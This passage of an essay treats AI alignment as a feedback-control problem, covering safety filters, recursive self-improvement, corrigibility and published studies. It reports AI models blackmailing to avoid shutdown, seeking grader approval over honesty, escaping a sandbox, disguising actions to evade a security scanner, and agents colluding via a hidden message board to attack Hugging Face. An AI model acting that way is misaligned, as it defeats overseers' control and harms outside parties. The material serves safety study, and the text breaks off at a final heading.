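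Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system. They built the filter from logs of 4,000 tasks performed by a well-behaved scripted agent that never came near the hazards. A simpler filter, which estimated risk directly from the same logs, certified the risk as zero because the logs contained no harm. A controller designed to cause harm got past this simpler filter every time.

They then tested their filter on the scripted agent and six versions of small language models, giving each 150 tasks. In 39 of those tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and mail them out. Without the filter, some agents never caused harm and the worst did so in 85% of tasks. With it, no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 tasks.

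The filter could also improve performance. It raised one model's task completion rate from 3% to 39%, because after the filter blocked a premature step, the model went back and asked for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at its least random setting, began every task with a forbidden call and never completed one.

The certificate holds only if the short list of facts includes everything that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that recorded whether the agent had confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission. But they stress that such a test can only show that a list is inadequate and cannot prove that it is complete. Someone can write a good list for a file system with six tools, but nobody knows what the list would have to contain for an agent with open access to the internet.

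#### Correcting a model from the inside

Amo Alonso and Pavone's method measures a feature as a weighted sum of activations. The controller acts only when the sum leaves its permitted range, and then it makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the sum back. For example, two activations of 2 and 1, with weights 3 and 4, give a sum of 10. If the limit is 5, the smallest correction lowers the activations to 1.4 and 0.2, which brings the sum to 5.

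In cited results, keeping a feature in range made a language model's text less negative without making it less natural, and slowed a simulated robot without reducing its success rate. *BarrierSteer* (2026) similarly uses a learned classifier to identify safe activations and a barrier function to steer the model back towards them. Keeping a feature in range at one moment prevents harm only if the feature captures what leads to harm later, since a cheerful sentence can still contain dangerous advice.

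Amo Alonso and Pavone also discuss whether a controller can bring a model to the desired behaviour at all. In one study they cite, researchers tried to adjust how formally a small model wrote by giving it feedback over five turns. They could reliably reach barely half of the range of formality. Telling a model to behave differently may therefore not work as a fallback, however early someone notices the problem.

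### Why a robot in a building has it easier

A slow robot in a building can usually stop wherever it is and remain safe, but an aircraft or a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't. Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always possible and safe. That was true in their file system, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave doctors with neither the old copy nor the new one.

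A robot can stay safe with an inaccurate sensor if the error has a known limit. If the car in the fog has a sensor that can read up to 2 metres too high, it can count on only 8 metres when the reading is 10, and must slow down from a speed of 4 to 3. But if a second sensor reports 10 clear metres whatever lies ahead, no speed above zero is safe. Safety tests could become like the second sensor if a model recognized them and behaved well only while they lasted. A larger safety margin wouldn't help, because the test result would no longer depend on how dangerous the model was.

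Finally, the part of the building that the robot has already seen must stay as it was. Suppose instead that another car may come out of the fog towards ours at 2 metres per step. To stop before the two meet, ours must drive at no more than 2 metres per step instead of 4. Even then it isn't safe, because the other car can still hit it after it stops. AI developers face a similar problem when they rely on old test results. After a release, users may discover a new way around the safeguards or connect the model to more powerful tools, so a model that was safe when its developer tested it can become dangerous without changing.

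## Each AI generation helping to build and align the next

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The system being controlled therefore changes in every round and helps decide how it changes, whereas a robot's safety filter keeps controlling the same robot. A flaw in one generation can pass into the next, because that generation may write training data, run experiments and check results for its successor.

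An older argument in AI safety holds that people must therefore give the first such system exactly the right values, because nobody can be sure of hitting such a small target from a distance. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) compares this with trying to reach Mars by pointing a rocket in exactly the right direction and never steering it. Slight turbulence during the launch would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres. Real missions don't need a perfect launch, because the rocket measures how far it is off course and fires its thrusters to correct the error. The essay proposes measuring and correcting alignment in the same way during every round of self-improvement.

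### What a company would measure and adjust

The sensors would be safety tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Together they should cover as many independent kinds of misalignment as possible and give results before the next round begins. AI developers have one advantage over refinery engineers, which is that they can read every number inside the system. But they can't yet interpret most of those numbers and, according to the essay, will probably need significant advances first.

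The actuators would be further training, direct edits to the weights, and steering of the model's activations. They needn't be precise, but applying one more strongly must move the system further in the intended direction. The controller also needs a target and a way to calculate the system's distance from it.

Because tests and corrections take time, the company would pause the AI after each round until they were finished. According to the essay, a mostly aligned AI would probably accept this. If each round involved weeks or months of retraining, people could take part in every round even without a pause.

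The case for optimism is that feedback can work without a full understanding of the system, as Amo Alonso and Pavone argue using the example of jet engines. Near the target, even a complicated system responds roughly in proportion to small pushes, so a crude controller can keep it there and remains adequate as long as it does. The essay concludes that a system that starts in a sensible place can stay in one "almost by induction", and suggests that models such as Claude may already be close enough to serve as a starting point.

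The argument that each AI generation can help align the next is an induction, like the proof of recursive feasibility. In that proof, a fallback action made each step follow from the last. With AI generations, each step depends on corrections removing old errors faster than new ones arrive.

### How an error changes from one round to the next

Let e be the amount of misalignment after a round, on some agreed scale. In the next round a share a of it survives, and the round adds one unit of new error:

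e′ = ae + 1

| Share of old error that survives, a | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | 443 |

If a is 0.8, misalignment levels off at 5, where each round removes a fifth of it, or one unit, and adds one unit back. The starting value hardly matters, which is the essay's point about rockets. If a is 1.1, misalignment grows without limit, and so does any error at the start.

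After five rounds, the three cases are still close together. A company with rough measurements could easily mistake 6.1 for 3.4, so a few good generations are weak evidence that *a* is below 1.

The new error must also stay bounded. If a is 0.8 but the changes between generations keep getting bigger, so that each round adds 10% more new error than the last, misalignment reaches 22 after 20 rounds and keeps rising.

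Delay can make an otherwise effective correction fail. Suppose errors grow by a tenth per round if left alone, and the company removes half of whatever it measures. With immediate measurements, misalignment settles at 2.5. With measurements from three rounds earlier, it climbs to 6.1 by round 6, falls to −2.5 by round 14 and climbs to 9.3 by round 22, and the swings keep growing. A negative value means an error in the opposite direction, as when a model that used to flatter people now contradicts them whatever they say. Pausing after each round removes this problem if the tests can find the error during the pause.

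This arithmetic does not apply to errors that nobody can correct afterwards. If each round carries an independent 2% chance of irrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 33% over 20 rounds (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 87% over 100. To keep the total below 1% over 20 rounds, a company would have to reduce the risk per round to about 0.05%.

The total risk could be lower if the risk per round fell quickly or the rounds shared a single cause of failure. A risk that starts at 2% and halves every round adds up to less than 4%, however many rounds follow. If every round is safe as long as the company's main safety test works, and there is a 2% chance that the test is worthless, the total risk never exceeds 2%. But a constant risk that is independent in each round eventually leads to failure, however small it is.

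### A vague target and an unreliable gauge

*Maintaining Alignment During RSI* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One wrote that engineers need control theory because they can't directly set the state of the system they're controlling, whereas an AI company can change any weight in its model. If the company had a clear target and could measure the distance to it, it could train the model until the distance was zero. But the commenter said it has neither, and "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

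This objection identifies the hard part. If training reduces only the misalignment that tests can detect, the rest can grow unnoticed. Suppose the detectable part follows the recursion with a = 0.8 and the hidden part with a = 1.1. After 20 rounds, the detectable part is 4.9 and the hidden part is 57, and better feedback on the detectable part wouldn't reduce the hidden part.

Another reader replied that pessimists think the goals are already wrong in the first system, not that small errors grow with each generation. They believe this system accepts correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting, and that its successors will start to gain from resisting as they become more capable. On this view, *a* can change. It could be 0.8 for twenty rounds and 1.1 from then on, with no sign of the change in the first twenty.

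A related objection is that the relevant properties of AI systems may change abruptly. Once a system crosses a capability threshold, a small change in training could produce a large change in behaviour. The essay recommends learning at least the rough dynamics of self-improvement, starting with toy models and weaker systems. One reader replied that this was the hard part and that control theory offered little insight into it.

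One reader pointed out that if every AI aligns its successor with itself instead of with people, the series drifts away from human values and from the values of every earlier AI. Nothing then corrects the errors, which is the case a = 1. If each generation copies the last with an error of one unit, 20 generations can end up 20 units from where they started if the errors are all in the same direction. If the errors are in random directions, they partly cancel, and the last generation is typically about 4.5 units away. People therefore have to compare each generation with a fixed standard, as well as with the generation before it.

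### Corrigibility as a safe set

A controller can stay within its limits without a target if it has an invariant set, meaning a set of states within those limits where it can always keep the system. For AI development, one candidate is the set of *corrigible* systems, which let people correct, retrain or shut them down and don't manipulate those people's decisions. People who disagree about nearly everything else might agree on keeping the ability to correct an AI.

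In 2017 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that a system that starts near it moves closer by itself. A roughly corrigible AI wants to help its overseers get what they want, and one thing they want is an AI they can correct. It should therefore help them find and repair flaws in its own corrigibility and make its successor more corrigible than it is. If Christiano is right, *a* is below 1 partly because the AI helps with the correction.

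Even then, people would need to know how wide the basin is. Suppose a is 0.8 while misalignment is below 10, but 1.1 above that, because the system starts to resist. Misalignment settles at 5 and can recover from an extra shock of up to 5 in one round. A shock of 6 takes it to 11, past the point of no return at 10, and there may be no visible sign that it has crossed. In the next two rounds it rises to 13.1 and then 15.4.

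Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes that systems naturally move towards corrigibility. In 2022 he argued that corrigibility conflicts with the pursuit of goals, because being shut down would prevent a system from achieving almost any goal. Training a system to pursue goals more effectively would then push it out of the basin.

Christiano's argument also depends on which flaw the system has. A corrigible AI will help repair flaws it recognises. But if training has taught it to seek its overseers' approval instead of keeping them well informed, as they wanted, it may treat more approval as an improvement and build a successor that is better at winning it. The AI would then move away from corrigibility while trying to do what it had learned.

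#### A formal guarantee and what it assumes

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers that give a mathematical reason for choosing a small target. The first models alignment as communication between people and AI systems that must reach approximate agreement about a set of objectives. Even if they are all perfectly rational and cooperative, the communication required in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of objectives. Aligning an AI with all human values would therefore be intractable.

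The second paper gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: wait for approval, preserve the off-switch, tell the truth, avoid large side effects, and do the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on one of the others. Suppose instead that an agent combined everything into a single score and lost 11 points for disabling its off-switch. It would leave the switch alone if no task could earn more than 10 points, but would disable it for a task that earned 12. The paper proves that no single unrestricted score can guarantee corrigibility in general, but that an agent following the five objectives in order is corrigible over many steps, as are the successors it builds.

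The guarantee allows for imperfect learning and planning, and the probability of failure grows in proportion to those errors instead of exponentially. But someone still has to train a real model to have these five objectives in this order. A commenter doubted that strict ordering would work in an uncertain world, because almost any action slightly changes the chance of satisfying the first objective and the agent might never get to the others. The author replied that the safety objectives are one-step tests that require no long-range prediction. The commenter accepted this as a point about the mathematics but thought it would be challenging to get an actual AI to care only about the next step.

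The second paper also proves that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will stay safe forever. Verifying safety over a fixed number of steps is feasible, so the paper recommends repeating such checks. As with the planner at the cliff, they protect a system only if each check also confirms that the system ends in a state from which recovery is possible, or covers more steps than recovery takes.

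### When an AI must prove its successor safe

If each AI could prove that its successor was safe, risk would not accumulate from one generation to the next. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to such a chain of proofs.

They considered an agent that acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The agent is trying to build a successor that uses the same rule and axioms. It can't list everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is smarter, so it needs a general argument that the successor will do only what the axioms prove safe, and that whatever the axioms prove safe is actually safe.

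The second half of that argument is the problem. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" only when it already proves X. So the agent can't establish in advance that its own axioms are trustworthy about actions it hasn't examined.

The agent can establish this for a weaker set of axioms, so it can approve a successor that uses those axioms. That successor can then approve one with weaker axioms still. If the first agent starts with 20 layers of axioms, each strong enough to establish this for the layer below, it can begin a chain of 20 approvals, but the last agent cannot approve a successor. The method therefore works only when the number of generations is known in advance.

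Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways around the obstacle, which applies only to agents that insist on this kind of proof. AI companies rely on tests instead. Testing avoids Löb's theorem but leaves some risk in every round, and those risks add up.

### Evidence that corrections work

Whether a is below 1 is partly an empirical question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections for a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

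| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

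Training on the advice worked as well as the best direct training while using about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in it never faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

Direct training also made the blackmail test a less reliable measure of misalignment, because it lowered the blackmail rate in the test scenarios without reducing misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that it had removed nearly all of the misalignment.

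AI systems can already find some corrections themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its safety scores without making it less capable. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that one generation could help to correct a bigger successor. But all ten failures had public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that automated research is riskier when only fallible human judgement can check the results.

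A correction may also fail to transfer from one model to another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour more widely. They succeeded with one open model, but two others improved much less. They suspect that newer models had less room for improvement and needed better training data than they had used.

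A model's earlier training can change what a correction does. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Feedback can still work, but only if the company measures the result each time instead of assuming that last year's method will work again.

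### What further training does to alignment

After correcting a model, a company will usually keep training it for other purposes. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether alignment survives reinforcement learning. They used four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first been trained on documents about the constitution. After reinforcement learning, those three were still better aligned than the fourth, and behaviour had continued to improve. But the researchers had chosen tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the earlier training on documents. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

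*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training aimed only at capability makes a model give more weight to what the grader rewards than to what people want. Because the two usually coincide, the researchers separated them by training one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but later found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

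| Stage of OpenAI's o3 in training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A company that rewarded honesty in its tests would have seen an improvement, even though the model's honesty had come to depend more on the grader. In a set of coding tasks, the versions of o3 also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. None of them had received safety training, so the result shows how capability training can change a model's behavior, but not whether later safety training would be enough to reverse the change.

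Højmark and colleagues explain why it may be difficult to train a model to value honesty. A model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty, so training can't favour one over the other. Punishing dishonesty may only teach the score-seeking model what the grader checks.

An equation from evolutionary biology makes this precise. The Price equation divides the change in the average of a trait z into selection and transmission:

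change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. E is an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of offspring.

For example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts get an average reward of 0.6, while the others get 0.5. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, and nothing else changes, the share rises to 11.8% after one round and 81% after twenty. If both kinds get the same average reward, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10%, so reward does nothing to remove the habit.

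*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a model that was learning to solve school math problems. Whether a feature became stronger or weaker depended on its initial correlation with reward, although the size and course of the change varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to estimate in advance how misalignment will change in the next round.

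More varied training may favour grader-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward can help with every kind of task, while a task-specific trick helps with only one. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, even an AI that very rarely reasons this way at first ends up doing so most of the time if its training tasks are varied enough. Kutasov and colleagues found that varied safety training generalises better, so variety may spread both good and bad habits, depending on what the tasks reward.

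### Traits over ten generations

These experiments cover one round of training or part of one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten rounds. They trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it produce number sequences. After removing every sequence that contained a word, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced the numbers for the next generation, and so on. Earlier research had shown that a preference can pass from one model to the next through such numbers in a single round.

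When the researchers asked the first model to choose an animal, all its answers mentioned owls. That fell to 56% of answers in the next generation and 21% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. The decline slowed over time, as the share kept rose from 86% in the earlier steps to 93% in the later ones.

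When the share passed on is below 1, good traits fade along with bad ones. If honesty passed from model to model at 90% per generation and nobody reinforced it, only about 12% would remain after 20 generations. Fading makes later models more like the original, so it helps only if the original is safer than the model whose traits are fading.

The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved in the owl direction, and found that the tenth generation kept 58% of the first model's shift. When they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every question during training, the internal shift was still there on every question, but the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so a behavioural test would have missed it. The internal measurement worked because the researchers had the first owl-loving models for comparison, and a company looking for an unknown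 flaw would have no such reference.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used ordinary text instead of numbers and tested seven traits. The researchers gave a model a trait, trained the next version on the model's own answers, and repeated this, while another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. Vo and colleagues report that the traits faded or held steady, except in rare runs where one grew stronger and the writing got worse. To avoid mistaking noise for growth, the study counted a trait as growing only if it gained at least 15 points, so it could have missed a slow increase.

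Both studies restarted from the same original model in each round, which prevents many changes from building up. They used small models with harmless or simple traits, and no model tried to influence its successor. In self-improvement, each generation would change the training methods as well as the data. The studies are some evidence against the idea that copying alone makes errors grow, but they don't give a value of *a* for self-improvement.

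### A disturbance that chooses its moment

Robust control assumes that disturbances stay within a known bound, but it can handle an opponent who chooses them within that bound. In the recursion with a = 0.8, suppose each round adds an error of either +1 or −1. If the sign is random, the errors partly cancel and misalignment is typically about 1.7. An opponent who always picks +1 drives it to 5, the level in the first row of the earlier table. An engineer can plan for this worst case by leaving a margin three times as wide as the one for random errors.

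The bound itself is harder to justify. Engineers can estimate the strongest likely gust from records of past wind because measuring the wind doesn't change it. A strategic AI, however, could keep its errors small until it expected a large one to succeed. A hundred rounds with errors below 1 would then be no evidence about the size of the next error. Højmark and colleagues report that several frontier models have reasoned about their graders during training without special prompting.

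Perrier suggests game theory for modelling deception. A game-theoretic controller is built to handle an opponent's best move, so its designers need to know which moves are possible. Knowing this is feasible for a system with a short list of permitted actions, but much less so when overseers have to anticipate a successor more capable than they are.

Limits on what the system can do could instead bound the error, since they hold whatever its goals are. People could deny it control over the tests and the final approval of training data, and allow only small changes between generations. The largest possible error would then depend on the system's access and the size of each change. But a more capable successor may do more with the same access, so people would have to reset the limits for each generation before they knew exactly what it could do.

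## OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from each one

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one. It calls this *iterative deployment*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains the reasoning. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and it concludes that releasing models helps safety because developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

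This practice resembles predictive control without a target. OpenAI proposes to take small steps and keep measuring "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". But the practice has no terminal condition, so it doesn't by itself require each release to leave a way back. OpenAI relies on other measures for that, such as tests before release, and accepts that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

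### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company was worried people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May and one about half the size in August, and studied the effects in between.

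OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists what the company had learned by then. In one group of readers, 72% found articles written by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Automatic detectors recognised generated text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9%. More than five other groups had already built their own copies of GPT-2, so holding it back could only delay its spread. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its research partners found a serious problem or people misused the half-size version. It released the full model later that year.

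OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made releasing models and learning from each one a general strategy. The company would deploy weaker systems first to minimise situations where people have only one chance to get things right. It also promised to change this plan significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

The 2025 statement describes GPT-2 differently, as an example of the outsized caution that made sense when OpenAI expected a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected that nobody had based the decision on a sudden jump and that the staged release was already iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI's own 2019 paper, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*,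 supports him by explaining that findings from the smaller models would guide what the company did with the larger ones.

Brundage cared about the history of GPT-2 because he thought the new account of it shifted the burden of proof. A company that concludes from GPT-2 that the worriers were wrong may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back. A robot's safety filter does the opposite and blocks any action that it can't verify is recoverable.

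The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew beforehand that GPT-2 would be harmless. A staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if companies also use it to work out when to stop.

### Smooth progress can still be too fast

Google DeepMind also relies on progress being gradual. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. If this is true, a company can test its safety methods on each system and prepare for the next few levels of capability, without preparing for an arbitrarily powerful AI.

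Under this assumption, a model may still improve suddenly at a task, provided the skill is narrow, the model doesn't go from hopeless to reliable in one step, and such surprises are rare enough to deal with one by one. Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were working to improve. They also report that AI performance on a narrow task almost never goes from chance level to above 90% in one round of scaling. They think a new training method is unlikely to change this but don't rule it out.

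Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and makes only small changes each time. He wasn't convinced that the changes between OpenAI's models are that small.

Even if he is wrong, we can't infer from the assumption how much progress will come in a given month or year. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing and research effort adds 10 points to a model's capability score, and a company needs three months to find and fix a problem. If effort grows tenfold in a year, capability rises by 2.5 points during those three months. If AI systems take over the research and effort grows tenfold every month, capability rises by 30 points in the same period. Capability rises smoothly with effort in both cases, but in the second the company will have replaced the model long before it finishes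 fixing the problem.

Shah and colleagues accept this and conclude that AI will have to do more of the safety work so that checking speeds up too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that if the demands on safeguards grow faster than the safeguards improve, the gap between them widens even without a jump. But the paper adds that a widening gap may still be small and may never become dangerous.

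In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond notes that the time people took to build each model also happened to give others time to examine the previous one and strengthen their defences. Recursive self-improvement would remove that time unless people deliberately restored it.

### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the strategy largely worked. The company had built a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the company let a limited number of its own staff use the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

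In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public competition in training small language models and to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The competition's rules called for public entries, and the model followed the rules instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and posted its entry. Earlier models had given up at that point.

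The model's abilities may have improved only gradually, but the sandbox still went from effective to ineffective in one generation. A fence 2 metres high keeps in a horse that can jump 1.9 metres, but not one that can jump 2.1. Mowshowitz calls this kind of change a "phase change", in which old precautions stop working even though AI progress looks steady.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions, and its reasoning and comments to the user openly described the disguise. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could miss what the sequence was leading to.

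OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

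The weeks of real use are better evidence than the replay, which covered only failures OpenAI already knew about. Training against known failures can raise test scores more than it improves behaviour elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude.

Testing before use was the only part of the control loop that failed. Monitoring during use caught the problem that the tests had missed, and the company's fallback, cutting off access, worked. The company could recover from the failure because few people were using the model, somebody was watching, and the model had done little lasting damage before the pause.

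OpenAI quickly closed the public entry but could not undo the disclosure. Other competitors had already read the entry, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model. This did no harm because the entry only described a faster way to train a small model. If it had described how to make a dangerous virus, closing it quickly would not have been enough.

### Ten weeks before OpenAI understood

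OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it discovered that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts of the two episodes whether they involved the same model.

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests in sandboxes that should have kept them apart from each other and from the internet. Many of the tasks seemed impossible. Looking for ways to cheat, the agents set up a shared message board, got online and attacked outside systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

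| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and others going online |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the message board but let the test continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which wipes the board; agents start a new one |
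| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion by AI agents |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The problem began 69 days before OpenAI understood it, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and analysed the intrusion, largely with its own AI, without knowing whose agents were behind it. After the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging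 Face had already done so.

OpenAI had detected the problem twice before the break-in. The observation in late May never became clear to the people who led the response in early July, and the staff who saw the alert in June decided it didn't require action. More tests wouldn't have fixed either failure. In a control loop, a measurement that doesn't reach anyone with the authority and the will to act adds as much delay as a slow sensor.

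OpenAI did have faster monitoring software, which reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company was using this software on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because the company has since tuned its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour.

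A day's warning also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a very severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on staff who would continue, as Brundage wanted.

OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. The investigators looked only at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and internal inquiry from the investigation. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly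 from the company itself.

OpenAI also found that attempts to tamper with the test environment had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that some of this cheating had earned rewards. This automatic feedback strengthened the behaviour from one training step to the next, while the feedback loop that depended on people took ten weeks to respond.

The model responsible for most of the attack was unreleased. The test itself harmed an outsider, although iterative deployment is based on the idea that release is the risky step and testing is the check on it. OpenAI had run the test with weaker safeguards than its products have. In a later experiment, giving a model the standard ChatGPT set-up could make it over a hundred times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins during their own tests.

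The damage was recoverable. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI locked away the model and stopped some of its training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. In August the company also restricted its new Astra models because tests suggested they had advanced hacking abilities. Their share of computing power fell by about 59% the following week, but the share for other models rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the reduction. Pausing one model is therefore a weaker fallback than it looks if the aim is to slow the company's research as a whole.

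### A mistake that nobody gets to correct

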